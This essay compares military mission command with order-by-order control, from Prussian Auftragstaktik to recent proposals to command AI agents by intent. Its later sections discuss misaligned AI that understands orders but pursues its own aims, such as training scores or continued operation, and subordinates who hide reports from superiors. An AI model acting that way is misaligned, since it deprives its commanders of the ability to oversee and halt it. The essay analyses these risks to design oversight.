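# Mission command and AI subordinates: how much latitude command by intent would give a misaligned system

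## Mission command and its alternative, order-by-order control

In mission command, a military superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. It descends from *Auftragstaktik*, a practice of the Prussian and German armies, and most Western militaries now say they practice it. Officers and researchers have recently begun to propose that commanders direct AI systems in the same way.

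Mission command is one approach to command and control, which the U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines as the authority and direction that a properly designated commander exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. Command is the lawful authority a person holds over forces by rank or assignment, together with responsibility for what those forces do. Control means regulating them by gathering reports, comparing events with the plan, and making adjustments. Every army needs both, but armies differ over how much the superior should decide. Under order-by-order control, the opposite extreme from mission command, the superior specifies or approves each significant action before the subordinate takes it. Military writers call something close to this "detailed command".

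Suppose a captain has to hold a bridge while a division crosses it. Under order-by-order control, her colonel places each platoon by map reference, sites the machine guns, fixes the hour of every patrol and forbids any move without his permission. If enemy engineers start building a crossing two kilometres upstream, she reports it and waits. A mission order is much shorter. It tells her to hold the bridge until 18:00 the next day so that the division can cross and attack the town beyond, and not to demolish the bridge without the colonel's consent. The captain picks her own positions. If the enemy starts building the upstream crossing, she can send a platoon there at once, because enemy troops on the near bank would also stop the division. The set of actions she may take without asking is her latitude. The clause about demolition is a control measure, an explicit limit on that latitude.

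Real operations combine the two. In the Army's example, an air assault needs precise synchronisation during the flight and landing, but much less during the ground manoeuvre that follows. A pursuit needs even less. In *MCDP 6* (1996), which it still lists as current, the U.S. Marine Corps likewise expects commanders to combine detailed and mission command according to the task, the enemy and above all the quality of their people.

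### The seven principles

The 2019 manual bases mission command on seven principles. The U.S. Space Force's *Mission Command* (2024) lists the same seven, and *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) uses them as the Army's definition of mission command.

Competence comes first. Commanders and subordinates must be able to do their jobs to standard, and the commander keeps assessing subordinates' competence to decide how much to entrust to them. Mutual trust is confidence that each can rely on the other. It grows as people see competence, character and commitment in one another over time, and the U.S. Army warns that there are few shortcuts to it. Commanders must also trust their subordinates, because a subordinate who expects blame for an honest mistake will stop making decisions. Shared understanding means a common grasp of the situation, the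 purpose and the problem. It begins with common schooling and doctrine, and it weakens when people stop talking. It does not require everyone to reach the same solution.

Two of the principles concern what the commander gives subordinates. Commander's intent is a statement of the operation's purpose and end state, the conditions that should hold when it is over. Subordinates use it to act without further orders when the plan fails, so the Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Mission orders state the result to achieve but not the method. They are a technique for writing orders and have no special format.

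The Army's model of such an order is a letter that Ulysses Grant sent to William Sherman on 4 April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Johnston's Confederate army, get as far into the enemy's interior as he could and damage its war resources. He wrote that he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman sent it six days later, with his own account of the purpose of the whole campaign. Soldiers today would call that reply a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains the mission back to the commander so that the commander can check whether they understand it the same way.

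Disciplined initiative is the duty to act without new orders when the existing ones no longer fit, while staying within the commander's intent. American doctrine requires such initiative and does not merely permit it. Risk acceptance, the last of the seven principles, means that the commander reduces hazards where possible and then knowingly accepts that some of these decisions will go badly. Commanders who delegate authority in this way remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it, so the colonel answers for what the captain does at the bridge.

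Commanders judge case by case how much latitude to give subordinates. The considerations the Army lists include trust, training, unit cohesion, the level of risk, the rules of engagement and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity. Commanders also reserve certain decisions for themselves.

### Where the doctrines differ

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write in *Meaningful Human Command* that NATO has made mission command its overarching philosophy of command, and that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all espouse it. Citing Sjøgren and Nilsson, they add that practice varies considerably among armies that claim the same principles.

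Some of the small differences in wording between these doctrines change what a subordinate is free to decide. American intent consists of purpose and end state, to which the commander may add key tasks that the force as a whole must perform. Australian doctrine of 2024 defines intent as "purpose, method and end state". An Australian colonel would therefore tell the captain something about how he wants the defence to work, for instance that he would rather delay the enemy well forward than fight on the bridge itself, which narrows her choices. Under NATO's definition, mission command describes the "what" without *necessarily* prescribing the "how", so the superior may still prescribe it. The British Army's leadership doctrine adopts a scheme from the writer Stephen Bungay that separates command, leadership and management, which concern the mission, people and the organisation respectively.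 Switzerland made a version of it official in 2025. The scheme is a way of analysing mission command and does not by itself move any decision up or down the chain of command.

The United States has an older disagreement about how widely mission command should apply. Joint doctrine, which binds all the services, treats it as one way to command among several, while the Army for years treated it as a complete philosophy. In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) criticised the Army's usage for assuming delegation, which they thought should be one possible answer to the question of who should decide. The Army moved partly toward their view in its 2019 doctrine revision. It conceded that it had used a single term for several different things, restored "command and control" as the name for the general activity, and tied decentralisation to what is "appropriate to the situation".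 Mission command remains the Army's approach, however, and commanders are still expected to allow as much freedom of action as acceptable risk permits.

### Why armies delegate

The most obvious reason for mission command is that communications can fail. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. By the Army's account, small parties cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever looked German or Italian, rather than spending hours trying to regroup. The most exaggerated German reports put the paratroopers' numbers at ten times the true figure. No headquarters could have ordered these actions, because none knew where the men were. In American joint doctrine, mission command is meant chiefly to let units that lose contact with their superiors carry on from the last mission they received.

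Mission command is also faster than order-by-order control. A decision that travels up the chain and back takes time, which the enemy uses. In *MCDP 6*, the Marine Corps openly accepts that its commanders give up precision and certainty for speed and agility, since nobody attains precision and certainty in war anyway. The argument for speed has grown stronger lately. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued by its vice chief of staff in October, describes a battlefield where persistent observation and growing lethality leave less time for decisions, and calls for AI and autonomous systems to reach formations "at scale".

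The person on the spot also usually sees more of what is happening than the staff behind, and even with perfect information, no commander could keep up with all the decisions a battle demands. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, thought the benefit of constant personal intervention was mostly illusory. He argued that a commander who does his subordinates' work ruins their effectiveness and takes on more tasks than he can finish.

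Hill and Niemi dispute most of this. They point out that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple won empires by denying independent decisions to the men in the ranks, and that the massed musketry of Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus also depended on tighter control. They argue that fast decisions help only when they are good, and cite Custer's use of mission command at the Little Bighorn as an example. The argument from local knowledge also weakens as sensors improve, since a distant staff officer may now see more of a battle than the battalion commander in it, and can detect electronic signals that human senses cannot. The ability to understand what one sees remains scarce, so they would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can still decide in time. Strategic risk and complex problems favour control at higher levels, while poor communications, fast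 decision cycles and a large number of simultaneous operations favour control at lower ones.

This is a fair correction to the historical case for delegation, which does lean on favourable examples. It is less convincing as a forecast that better sensors, which make order-by-order control possible, will also improve decisions at the top. According to a 2025 thesis by Major Salvatore Corrado, summarised in the U.S. Army Transformation and Training Command's *Mission Command*, senior commanders who can watch a battle live tend to step in when a subordinate departs slightly from what they expected, and this erodes trust on both sides.

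Hill and Niemi expected meaningful human control of autonomous weapons to move to higher levels of command, because weapons that coordinate among themselves will act faster than any nearby human can usefully intervene. They wrote before anyone could give a software agent a mission in ordinary language, but their premise about speed also counts against order-by-order control of AI, because a human who must approve every significant action slows the machine to human pace.

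### What exactly is decentralised

Many authors summarise mission command as centralised planning with decentralised execution, as Jensen and Kwon do for mission-type orders. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and mission command, rejects this formula and says NATO's definition encourages it. It argues that every army decentralises execution, including Russia's, which is the standard example of detailed command. If mission command delegated only execution, the term would describe every army. On this reading, only the intent belongs at the centre, and anything else a headquarters keeps for itself departs from *Auftragstaktik*.

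The objection holds against the slogan, but American doctrine is closer to the article's position than its vocabulary suggests. Although the Army speaks of "decentralized execution", it defines this as delegating the authority to make decisions and adjust tasks, and it expects subordinates to use initiative in planning and preparation as well as execution. It keeps the intent at the centre, along with a concept of operations that coordinates the units' efforts. In *Creating Effective Command and Control*, the Marine Corps has seniors assign the mission, explain the intent and leave subordinates as free as possible to choose how to accomplish it.

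In the bridge example, the captain's job depends on which reading applies. If she controls only execution, the colonel has seen and approved a plan before anyone moves, and she is free to adapt it. If she controls everything except the intent, she writes the plan, and the colonel may first learn of it from her backbrief, or from the results if there was no time for one. Anyone who proposes "mission command for AI" has to choose between these readings, and the second gives the AI much more latitude.

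### AI agents and misaligned systems

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted in training until they produce useful output. It becomes an agent when engineers add what Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, calls scaffolding: tools, a memory, and loops in which it plans, acts and checks the outcome. An agent can pursue a goal over many steps without a human prompting each one. According to Nichols, the models of 2023 had about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a human expert four minutes. By August 2026, models had the same chance on tasks of more than 16 hours, the limit of what the testing organisation METR can reliably measure. Their ability is still uneven. One Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a much older model had managed.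 Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports on documents that show the US military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. An AI subordinate is an agent that holds a place in a chain of command and receives missions from a human commander.

A misaligned system is an AI whose actual aims differ from those its commander means it to have, whether or not it hides the difference. This can happen because developers train a model until its behaviour looks right, and several different sets of aims can produce the same good behaviour in training. Military authors often use "misalignment" for something milder. In the article on AI and military decision-making, it means a gap between what the human intended and what the machine did, caused by a misunderstood command or an unforeseen change in the surroundings. An AI that takes "hold the bridge" to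 mean stopping all traffic, including the friendly division, has this milder fault, and a clearer order or a backbrief would probably fix it. A system misaligned in the stronger sense may understand the colonel perfectly and give a flawless backbrief, yet still work towards something else, such as a high score on its training measure or its own continued operation.

Human subordinates have private aims too, and armies have long dealt with ambitious, frightened and disloyal officers. Under mission command, they do so largely by selecting and shaping their people. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* lists a common ethos, from squad leaders to senior officers, as one of the practice's prerequisites. Mission command depends heavily on this ethos because the main limit on initiative is the commander's intent, which the subordinate must apply, often while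 out of contact. A captain who wants what her colonel wants will apply it honestly. An AI subordinate may want something different, which raises the questions of how much more it could do under a mission order than under order-by-order control, and which of the doctrine's safeguards would still restrain it.

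## How the Prussian and German armies delegated, and what officers did with the freedom

The Prussian army began to delegate deliberately in 1858, and the German armies that succeeded it kept some form of the practice until 1945. How officers used this latitude depended a good deal on rank. Most junior commanders stayed close to their orders, often because a superior was nearby. Several senior generals went far beyond theirs, and some hid it.

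### The order of 1858 and the wars of unification

In 1858 Prince William became regent for his ailing brother, King Frederick William IV, and put Albrecht von Roon, a fairly junior major-general, in charge of reorganising the army. Roon wanted peacetime training to produce officers who thought and acted for themselves. On 16 December the prince issued a Cabinet Order later known as the "Magna Charta of Independence", which the historian David Stahel quotes in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*. The prince warned that if superiors intervene too early, their subordinates lose their joy in the service and never learn independence, while the superiors keep doing the job they held before. He made it the generals' duty to oppose this "evil".

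The order's effect depended largely on whether commanders acted on it. Prince Friedrich Karl, a former pupil of Roon's, did so in III Corps, where he tried to train officers to decide and act on their own responsibility. He wrote that no other army had officers so independent of their superiors, and he told of a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly obeying an order he should have known to disobey. But Stahel points out that the old system was rigid. Training, tradition and an insular culture still determined much of what a Prussian officer would think, which left him fairly little room for discretion. His superiors could probably give him more freedom because they had a good idea of what he would do.

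Moltke applied the same approach to large formations. Armies had grown too big for one man to watch, and better rifles and artillery forced troops to spread out. In instructions of 1869, he advised senior commanders to order no more than was absolutely necessary and to avoid planning beyond what they could foresee. The highest headquarters would issue the shortest orders, and each level below would add the detail it needed. Advocates of delegation often quote his remark that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) pairs it with his remark that abandoning a settled plan "without the most pressing necessity" was a serious matter. Lythgoe reads Moltke as expecting planning to bring troops to battle in a favourable position, and the results of the battle to shape the next plan.

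The General Staff later published cases from the wars of 1864 to 1871 as models for its officers. Sonnenberger (2013) reviewed them in *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* and found that the staff valued initiative almost regardless of the result. On 2 February 1864, in the war against Denmark, Prince Friedrich Karl's corps had orders to secure a neck of land eight kilometres wide. He reached it by nine in the morning and went on to attack the river crossing at Missunde, his objective for the next day. The attack failed, with fewer than 200 casualties. Moltke had judged a crossing there very difficult, yet the official account praised the prince's independent decision.

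At Königgrätz in 1866, where Prussia defeated Austria, General von Bonin had permission to advance without waiting for his direct superior's orders. He waited anyway, and his vanguard arrived at half past four in the afternoon. Constantin von Alvensleben of the Guards marched without waiting and brought relief around noon, when the Prussians fighting in the Swiepwald forest were close to defeat. He received Prussia's highest decoration for valour.

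In the 1870 war against France, Moltke wanted Karl von Steinmetz's First Army to attack the flank and rear of French forces while the Second Army held them in front. Steinmetz instead marched straight at the French at Spicheren, across roads reserved for the Second Army, and ruined the plan for an encirclement near the border. The attackers lost two men for every one the French lost. Moltke then replaced general directives with direct orders for the First and Second Armies and fixed their roads himself, but he left the Third Army its freedom. Steinmetz tried to keep his own freedom by hiding the location of his headquarters. After the battle of Mars-la-Tour in mid-August, Moltke returned to general directives for all three armies.

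Historians disagree about the junior officers of these wars. Stahel, drawing on Stephan Leistenschneider's 2001 study, writes that young officers often made up for their superiors' mistakes and seldom waited long before helping a neighbouring unit. Nelsen (1987), in *Auftragstaktik*, writes that captains and lieutenants had to make decisions they had not been trained to make, frequently with disastrous results. Both accounts can be true of an army that had changed its doctrine faster than its habits. In August 1870 General August von Goeben was still telling his subordinate generals to act independently, because so many officers believed that nobody should act without an order.

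### The normal-tacticians and the regulations

The argument continued after the victory. A group of officers known as the "normal-tacticians", led by Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted the army to cut discretion sharply and make standard procedures binding. They argued that an attack under modern fire was so complicated that only uniform, thoroughly drilled forms could bring mass and firepower to bear. Enemy fire already scattered the troops, and they thought independent junior officers would scatter them further. They also feared for discipline, since an officer allowed to interpret his orders might interpret them as he pleased.

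Sigismund von Schlichting led the other side. *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, an essay on a website about the German army of 1914, summarises his argument that modern combat made mission-type command necessary, because firing lines had become so thin that company officers could no longer tightly control their own platoons, whatever the regulations demanded. But he did not want independence to become an absolute law, and he accepted that commanders had to restrict it in some situations.

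Leistenschneider's study, the standard work on the origins of Auftragstaktik, follows this "paper war" through to 1906. He argues that part of the officer corps pushed the practice through against the rest. He rejects the idea that it grew naturally out of Prussian tradition, or that it came directly from the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory over Prussia in 1806. The word "Auftragstaktik" appeared only in the 1890s, alongside rival terms such as *Auftragsverfahren*, and writers of the time already used it loosely.

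The drill regulations of 1888 committed the army to delegation by requiring a battalion commander to give his companies missions and leave the method to them. He could intervene directly in their platoons only when an obvious misunderstanding or mistake threatened to take the battle in an unintended direction. According to Sonnenberger, Wilhelm II threatened in the foreword to retire officers who restricted the leeway that the regulations deliberately left. The dispute over delegation continued until German observers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, which strengthened the case for dispersed troops under independent leaders. The regulations of 1906 then confirmed the principle, making it a duty to depart from an order that no longer fit the situation, but they also warned officers against arbitrary decisions that disregarded the whole.

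They also told every leader that failing to act was a worse fault than choosing the wrong action. The manuals of 1921 and 1933 repeated this almost word for word, and the 1933 manual applied it to the youngest soldier. According to Nelsen, the reasoning was that no leader in battle has the information to find a perfect solution, so he should choose a reasonable one quickly. A decent plan carried out at once beats a superb plan carried out much later. Some of these decisions would lose a local fight, but the initiative of all leaders together would win the battle. An officer was not disgraced for taking a prudent risk and failing, but he was for waiting for instructions when the situation called for action.

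This was sound as long as officers made honest mistakes, but it also protected those who acted dishonestly. An officer who attacked because he wanted the credit looked much like one who had made the approved kind of mistake, and an officer who stopped to ask looked timid. Karl Woide, a Russian general who admired the Prussian system, saw the danger early. According to Panagiotis Gkartzonikas in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023), Woide's 1895 book was the first devoted entirely to the subject. Woide wanted armies to make initiative obligatory, but only within defined limits, because it could do harm as well as good. He did not count attacking regardless of circumstances, or marching automatically towards the sound of the guns, as initiative.

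### Independent generals and supervised captains

In August 1914, General Hermann von François disregarded his orders and attacked the Russians at the border as they advanced into East Prussia. He did not tell his army headquarters, which learned of the battle when his artillery asked for more ammunition. He won and suffered no consequences.

In the west, the German plan required several armies to coordinate their movements. The younger Moltke, the field marshal's nephew, directed them from Koblenz and then Luxembourg, through a transmitter whose messages often arrived up to 24 hours late. Alexander von Kluck turned his First Army on his own initiative, which blocked the Second Army's advance and exposed the whole right wing to an attack from Paris. The commander of the Third Army insisted on a day of rest while the gap beside him grew to 30 kilometres. French and British troops pushed into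 the gaps between the armies, and the offensive collapsed. Kluck had some reason to expect the turn to work, since his chief of staff had taken part in a 1905 exercise in which the same manoeuvre succeeded. But he judged the situation from one army's position, and the plan depended on what the others were doing. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik*, from the same website, suggests that the younger Moltke had misread his uncle, who kept his directives short largely because his communications could carry nothing longer. The nephew probably took this for a doctrine of loose leadership.

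Marco Sigg's 2014 study traces Auftragstaktik from 1869 to 1945 and looks closely at three divisions on the Eastern Front. Stahel reports that Sigg found surprisingly little of it at the lower tactical levels. Radio and the German habit of leading from the front let senior officers direct their subordinates so closely that the subordinates had little room or need to act independently. In 1944 the head of training for a reserve army put the proportions at 5% deviation from orders and 95% adherence. Sigg's divisions were mostly defending in 1942 and 1943, so an attacking force might have shown more initiative. Still, Ångström (2025), reviewing the book's Swedish edition in *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik*, draws the general lesson that Auftragstaktik was an emergency solution, for seizing a fleeting chance when a subordinate could not reach his superior or had good reason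 to know what his superior would want, and that the German army otherwise commanded through plans and hierarchy. Rickard (2022), in *The Full Will of the Commander*, likewise argues that German commanders kept more control than is usually thought and, by commanding from the front, guarded against the weaknesses of Auftragstaktik.

Some officers had expected technology to have this effect. Without denying that delegation had worked, they argued in interwar military journals that radio reduced the friction between levels of command, and therefore the need for independence. Sigg's evidence suggests that they were largely right at low levels.

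Higher commanders, by contrast, repeatedly insisted on their own freedom of action, Sigg found, even where this contradicted the intent of their orders. He blamed ambition, rivalry, resentment of superiors, an inflated view of their own circumstances and a constant overestimation of what an attack could achieve. By the Second World War, Stahel writes, it was not unusual for senior officers to pursue their own preferences on the pretext that they were following orders "to destroy the enemy". An aim that broad let a general present almost any attack he favoured as obedience. The normal-tacticians had foreseen this abuse half a century earlier.

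Heinz Guderian's advance through France is the best-documented example in Sonnenberger's thesis. On 15 May 1940 his superior, Ewald von Kleist, ordered a halt so that the infantry could catch up, but Guderian ignored the order. When Kleist confronted him two days later, Guderian asked to be relieved. Kleist agreed, but within hours Guderian had his corps back, with orders to leave his command post where it was and send forward only strong reconnaissance. Guderian went forward himself and kept in touch with the command post by cable so that German signals intelligence would not notice his advance. Like Kleist, he wanted to win the campaign, but he also wanted to prove his own theories about massed tanks.

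Steinmetz, François and Guderian all hid information that their superiors needed. This matters for any scheme that relies on a commander to step in when a subordinate goes too far, because the subordinate who most needs watching has the strongest reason to withhold reports.

It is often hard to say which of these acts were abuses. Sigg saw only a thin line between exceeding one's authority and acting independently in the spirit of the commander's intention. Armies have tended to judge by the result. In May 1940, Erwin Rommel had orders to secure a bridgehead over the Meuse. He instead drove deep into the French rear and lost contact with his superiors, but his success was taken as justification. Ångström criticizes writers who similarly count delegation as Auftragstaktik only when it succeeds. That prevents them from learning whether delegation causes success, and they overlook cases where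 it caused needless losses or delayed a larger attack.

### Sedan, Sinai and the limits of decentralisation

Lythgoe, who taught at the U.S. Army's staff college, disagreed with officers who wanted the Army to imitate the Germans by decentralising as far as possible. He thought these officers had misunderstood the German example, and he used the crossing of the Meuse at Sedan to show why.

Guderian's corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing extensively before the campaign. When it reached the river on 12 May 1940, his chief of staff issued a detailed order, and the 1st Panzer Division's own order included a table coordinating its supporting fire. The next day that division broke through in the centre while the French checked the divisions on either side. Its commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pressed on during the night without orders, knowing Guderian would want him to. By morning he held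 a narrow salient with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks, and the French were massing armour against him. Guderian, who was forward with the division, raced back to the bridgehead and had his staff rush a tank regiment across. It narrowly beat the French to a ridge near Bulson and threw back their attack. Guderian's coordination kept Kirchner's advance from ending in a crippling defeat.

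Guderian controlled the crossing closely and, within days, escaped his superiors' control. His conduct fits the division by rank that Sigg found across the army.

Lythgoe's second case is Israel, which adopted German tactical doctrine in the 1950s and decentralised even further than the Germans had. In the Suez campaign of 1956, its brigades fought almost independently, with little more than mission orders and the commander's intent. Some succeeded and others did not. They failed to support each other and frequently fired on their own side. Israeli commanders concluded that they had given the brigades too much independence. In the Six-Day War of 1967, division commanders made sure that brigades supported each other, and commanders above them coordinated the divisions. The new system was highly successful and still left room for improvisation. Israel Tal's division fought along the Mediterranean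 coast in a way that only vaguely resembled its plan, while Ariel Sharon's made a tightly controlled attack on the strongpoint at Umm-Qatef.

The two wars were eleven years apart, and more than the command system had changed between them, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from coordination. It does show capable, motivated brigades harming one another while each pursued the intent it had received. This could happen without any brigade having a private aim, because the brigades did not know what the others were doing and could not learn it from the intent.

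Lythgoe thinks shared understanding decays in combat, and he wants commanders to renew it in a continuous cycle rather than return to order-by-order control. Commanders coordinate with the fewest controls the situation allows and communicate their intent. Subordinates then act on their initiative and report, and the commanders coordinate again. In his view, junior leaders who regard reporting as micromanagement have misunderstood mission command, because reports make their initiative safe for everyone else.

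### What delegation needed in order to work

Defenders of wide delegation can answer that the German practice already contained most of what Lythgoe asks for. In Nelsen's account, a subordinate could abandon a task only in exceptional cases and within the commander's intent. He had to get prior approval if he could, and justify himself afterwards. Commanders stayed well forward, visited their subordinates often and stepped in when they saw something clearly unsound. Sigg, whose research did most to show that the legend was exaggerated, still defended the principle. He wrote in MS&T Magazine (2011) that Auftragstaktik does not mean "go ahead" and requires an unambiguous aim, open communication and mutual trust.

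Nelsen also answered the argument about radio. He expected electronic warfare to cut units off from their headquarters again, and he noted that battles had become faster. At the U.S. Army's National Training Center, the pace of the enemy's attack usually overwhelmed battalion commanders who tried to control even part of their force in detail.

This reply defends supervised delegation and does not rebut Lythgoe's criticism of extreme decentralisation. It also describes how the German system was meant to work, but Steinmetz and Guderian broke its rules about intent and approval.

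The U.S. Army had already begun to adopt the German concept when Nelsen was urging it to do so, and its field manuals of 1982 and 1986 emphasised mission orders. According to *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026), the 1993 manual defined commander's intent and warned that decentralisation demands well-trained subordinates, and the term "mission command" entered Army doctrine in 2003. Gkartzonikas reports the view of David Barno and Nora Bensahel that mission command often remains an aspiration in American operations because of bureaucracy, micromanagement, aversion to risk and distrust. Historians also disagree about whether other armies can adopt it. Robert Citino ties it to the society that produced it, while Martin van Creveld and Stephen Bungay think that other armies can learn it.

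Both sides can cite the work the Germans put into preparing their officers. The army tried to end hazing in its cadet schools, and the historian Jörg Muth connects this reform with the independent thinking that Auftragstaktik required. Superiors and subordinates spent long hours together on map exercises and field problems, until each knew how the other thought. A captain with this education could infer what a brief statement of intent left out, and his commander could anticipate how he would act on it.

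This common schooling restrained the generals much less. It had taught them to prize boldness, and by the time they commanded corps and armies they also had rivals to outdo and reputations to protect. A general could act on all these motives and still be obeying an order to destroy the enemy. When shared habits failed to restrain him, only a superior who found out in time and had the power to withdraw his latitude could stop him. Moltke reined in Steinmetz this way, but Kleist failed to rein in Guderian.

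## Proposals to command AI agents by intent

In 2025 and 2026, several officers and defence researchers proposed that commanders tell AI agents what to achieve and let the agents work out how. They mostly agree that a human cannot approve every action an agent takes, but disagree about how much to delegate and whether agents should decide on the use of force. None of their proposals is official US policy, although the US armed forces have begun to field AI agents and plan to give them more to do.

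### The case against approving each action

Governments and researchers have long discussed autonomous weapons in terms of "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues define this as a supervisory relationship in which a human operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. The operator must know enough about what the system is doing, and have enough time, to make a real decision, but need not steer it by hand. Earlier writers wanted trained operators with clear information, a working means to redirect the system or shut it down, a tested and predictable design, and clear accountability from initial design to retirement.

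Hepworth and colleagues would replace this with "meaningful human command", in which a commander delegates authority by stating an intent and the machine acts on its own initiative within it. They took the term from a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who meant something narrower. Devitt proposed that commanders set out in advance what an autonomous system may do in various situations, much as patients leave directives about their medical care. Under Hepworth and colleagues' proposal, the commander puts the intent into a form the machine can process. The machine may then break its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. Robots would hold an equivalent of rank that shows which missions each is fit for.

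Hepworth and colleagues mainly argue that the more closely an army meets the demand for control, the less it gains from autonomy. Armies want autonomous systems because these can decide faster than people and keep working when communications fail. But if an operator must watch constantly and be ready to step in, the system needs a continuous link, which an enemy can disrupt, and it can act only as fast as the operator can react. The researchers also argue that armies already assign responsibility through command, so a standard built around an individual operator fits them badly.

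This argument is strong against order-by-order control but weaker against meaningful human control as they define it. A supervisor who reads a machine's reports and can halt it at any moment doesn't slow it down unless they halt it. The two aims conflict only when the link fails or the machine acts too fast for anyone to follow. If the system is misaligned, its commander would want to keep the power to halt it above any other.

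Meaningful human command does keep some limits. In its fictional example, a robot vehicle evacuating a casualty has thresholds beyond which it must report or ask, and it behaves only in ways that testers have certified. But Hepworth and colleagues leave open how anyone would verify that a machine acts under the same norms as a human subordinate. They imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere because a quirk in its reward function, the score its software tries to maximise, makes it favour familiar data. The vehicle is harmless, but it has picked up a goal that nobody meant it to have, and the soldiers mistake this for loyalty to the sergeant.

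Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University make a different case against relying on approval in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026). They think a human veto over the final strike comes too late. By then the software may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the human chooses from a narrow set of options the machine has prepared. Requiring approval at every earlier step would restore a real choice but sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

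Their point holds even when communications are perfect. A colonel who approves every move the captain makes at the bridge still depends on her for the list of possible moves. An AI that draws up that list has some influence over the outcome under either form of command, and a misaligned system could use that influence.

### Writing the intent into the software

Annett and Giordano therefore propose building the commander's intent into the software before the operation begins, an approach they call "synthesized command and control". Engineers would translate intent and rules of engagement into constraints and weightings that shape everything the system does. Humans would then exercise authority mostly by designing and adjusting those settings, and less by making decisions during the fight.

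They explain the idea by analogy with a filter in signal processing, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. They treat an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, *A(f)*, in which the low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives, and the high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, *W(f)*, sets how strongly the agent may express each kind of behaviour, given the mission, the acceptable risk and the circumstances. Applying *W(f)* to *A(f)* gives *S(f)*, what the system actually does. The filter preserves the low frequencies and turns the high ones up or down. For example, an AI defending the bridge would keep to "hold until 18:00" throughout, while the weighting might let it shift its sensors freely and suppress any sudden move towards demolition.

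The proposal is still a sketch. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure a decision's frequency or how to turn an order into a weighting function. They also define *S(f)* in two ways, as the system's realised behaviour in the text and as a set of supervisory constraints in the diagram caption. A deeper problem is that the scheme treats the stable part of an agent's behaviour as the part that carries the commander's purpose. A misaligned agent's own aim could be just as stable, and the filter would then preserve it along with the commander's intent.

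Annett and Giordano are warier of agents than this scheme suggests. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (2025), they responded to an article that praised business software for reasoning and acting by itself. They called the commercial model of agents as "primary drivers" fundamentally inappropriate for military command. An AI that does something nobody programmed or anticipated can exceed its commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". They also value a human commander's ability to change the pace of events. Agents built for speed, facing an enemy's agents, could escalate a conflict faster than anyone could understand or control.

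Annett and Giordano's position differs considerably from mission command, which exists largely for situations that nobody anticipated. Under mission command, a captain who does something unplanned to keep the enemy off the near bank is doing her duty. Annett and Giordano want the machine to carry the commander's purpose, but they distrust the initiative that would normally go with it. The instructions they would write into the software resemble a very detailed order, prepared in advance for many possible situations, more than a mission order. The Prussian normal-tacticians, who wanted to bind junior officers to standard procedures, had a similar preference.

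Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, goes much further and expects AI to control military operations entirely in wars after 2030, at least in the early engagements that decide them. He thinks any country will lose if it insists on keeping a human "in the loop", approving each significant action, or "on the loop", watching and able to step in. People would mainly contribute the commander's intent, which they would have to settle before the fighting. He concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than they do now, although they will no longer direct the battles.

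Lacey's forecast depends on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. He doubles the most pessimistic timeline he considers and still expects it by 2035. He also assumes that the even more capable systems that follow will "remain aligned", although whether they will is what a commander would most need to know. Because he has removed the people whose job was to watch the battle, nobody would be following it closely enough to notice if that assumption failed.

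Lacey's argument from speed also supports only part of his claim about losing. Speed matters most in exchanges that last seconds, such as missile defence. Moving and supplying a division takes days, so a commander who reviewed those decisions would lose little from the delay.

### Agents as members of a unit

Nichols, a cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, makes the most practical of the proposals. He wants the Pentagon to choose about six officers who understand both AI agents and mission command, and to give each of them a unit made up mostly of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten humans: a commander, a deputy, a mission commander, a technical certifying officer, a lawyer and five non-commissioned officers. Agents would fill every other position. The units would carry out real missions, starting with intelligence and cyber operations and later expanding to other operations that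 do not use physical force, which is as far as Nichols would go for now.

Nichols expects commanders to limit these agents much as they limit human subordinates. The lawyer would settle authorities and boundaries before a mission, and the orders would specify when to abort and when to escalate. Each unit would keep its mission orders and a record of which model versions it used, what tasks its agents received and when humans intervened. It would also count how many agents its own agents had created and how many tasks they had issued that no human wrote. Hepworth and colleagues allow machines to delegate to other machines, but Nichols would also measure how often they do so.

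Nichols wants units to run models on hardware they control where they can. An agent that depends on a company's distant servers stops working when the connection fails. It also answers to the company, and Nichols thinks an agent can have only one commander. He would have the pilot units evaluate whether agents still carry out the commander's intent when they are out of contact, which he considers the decisive test.

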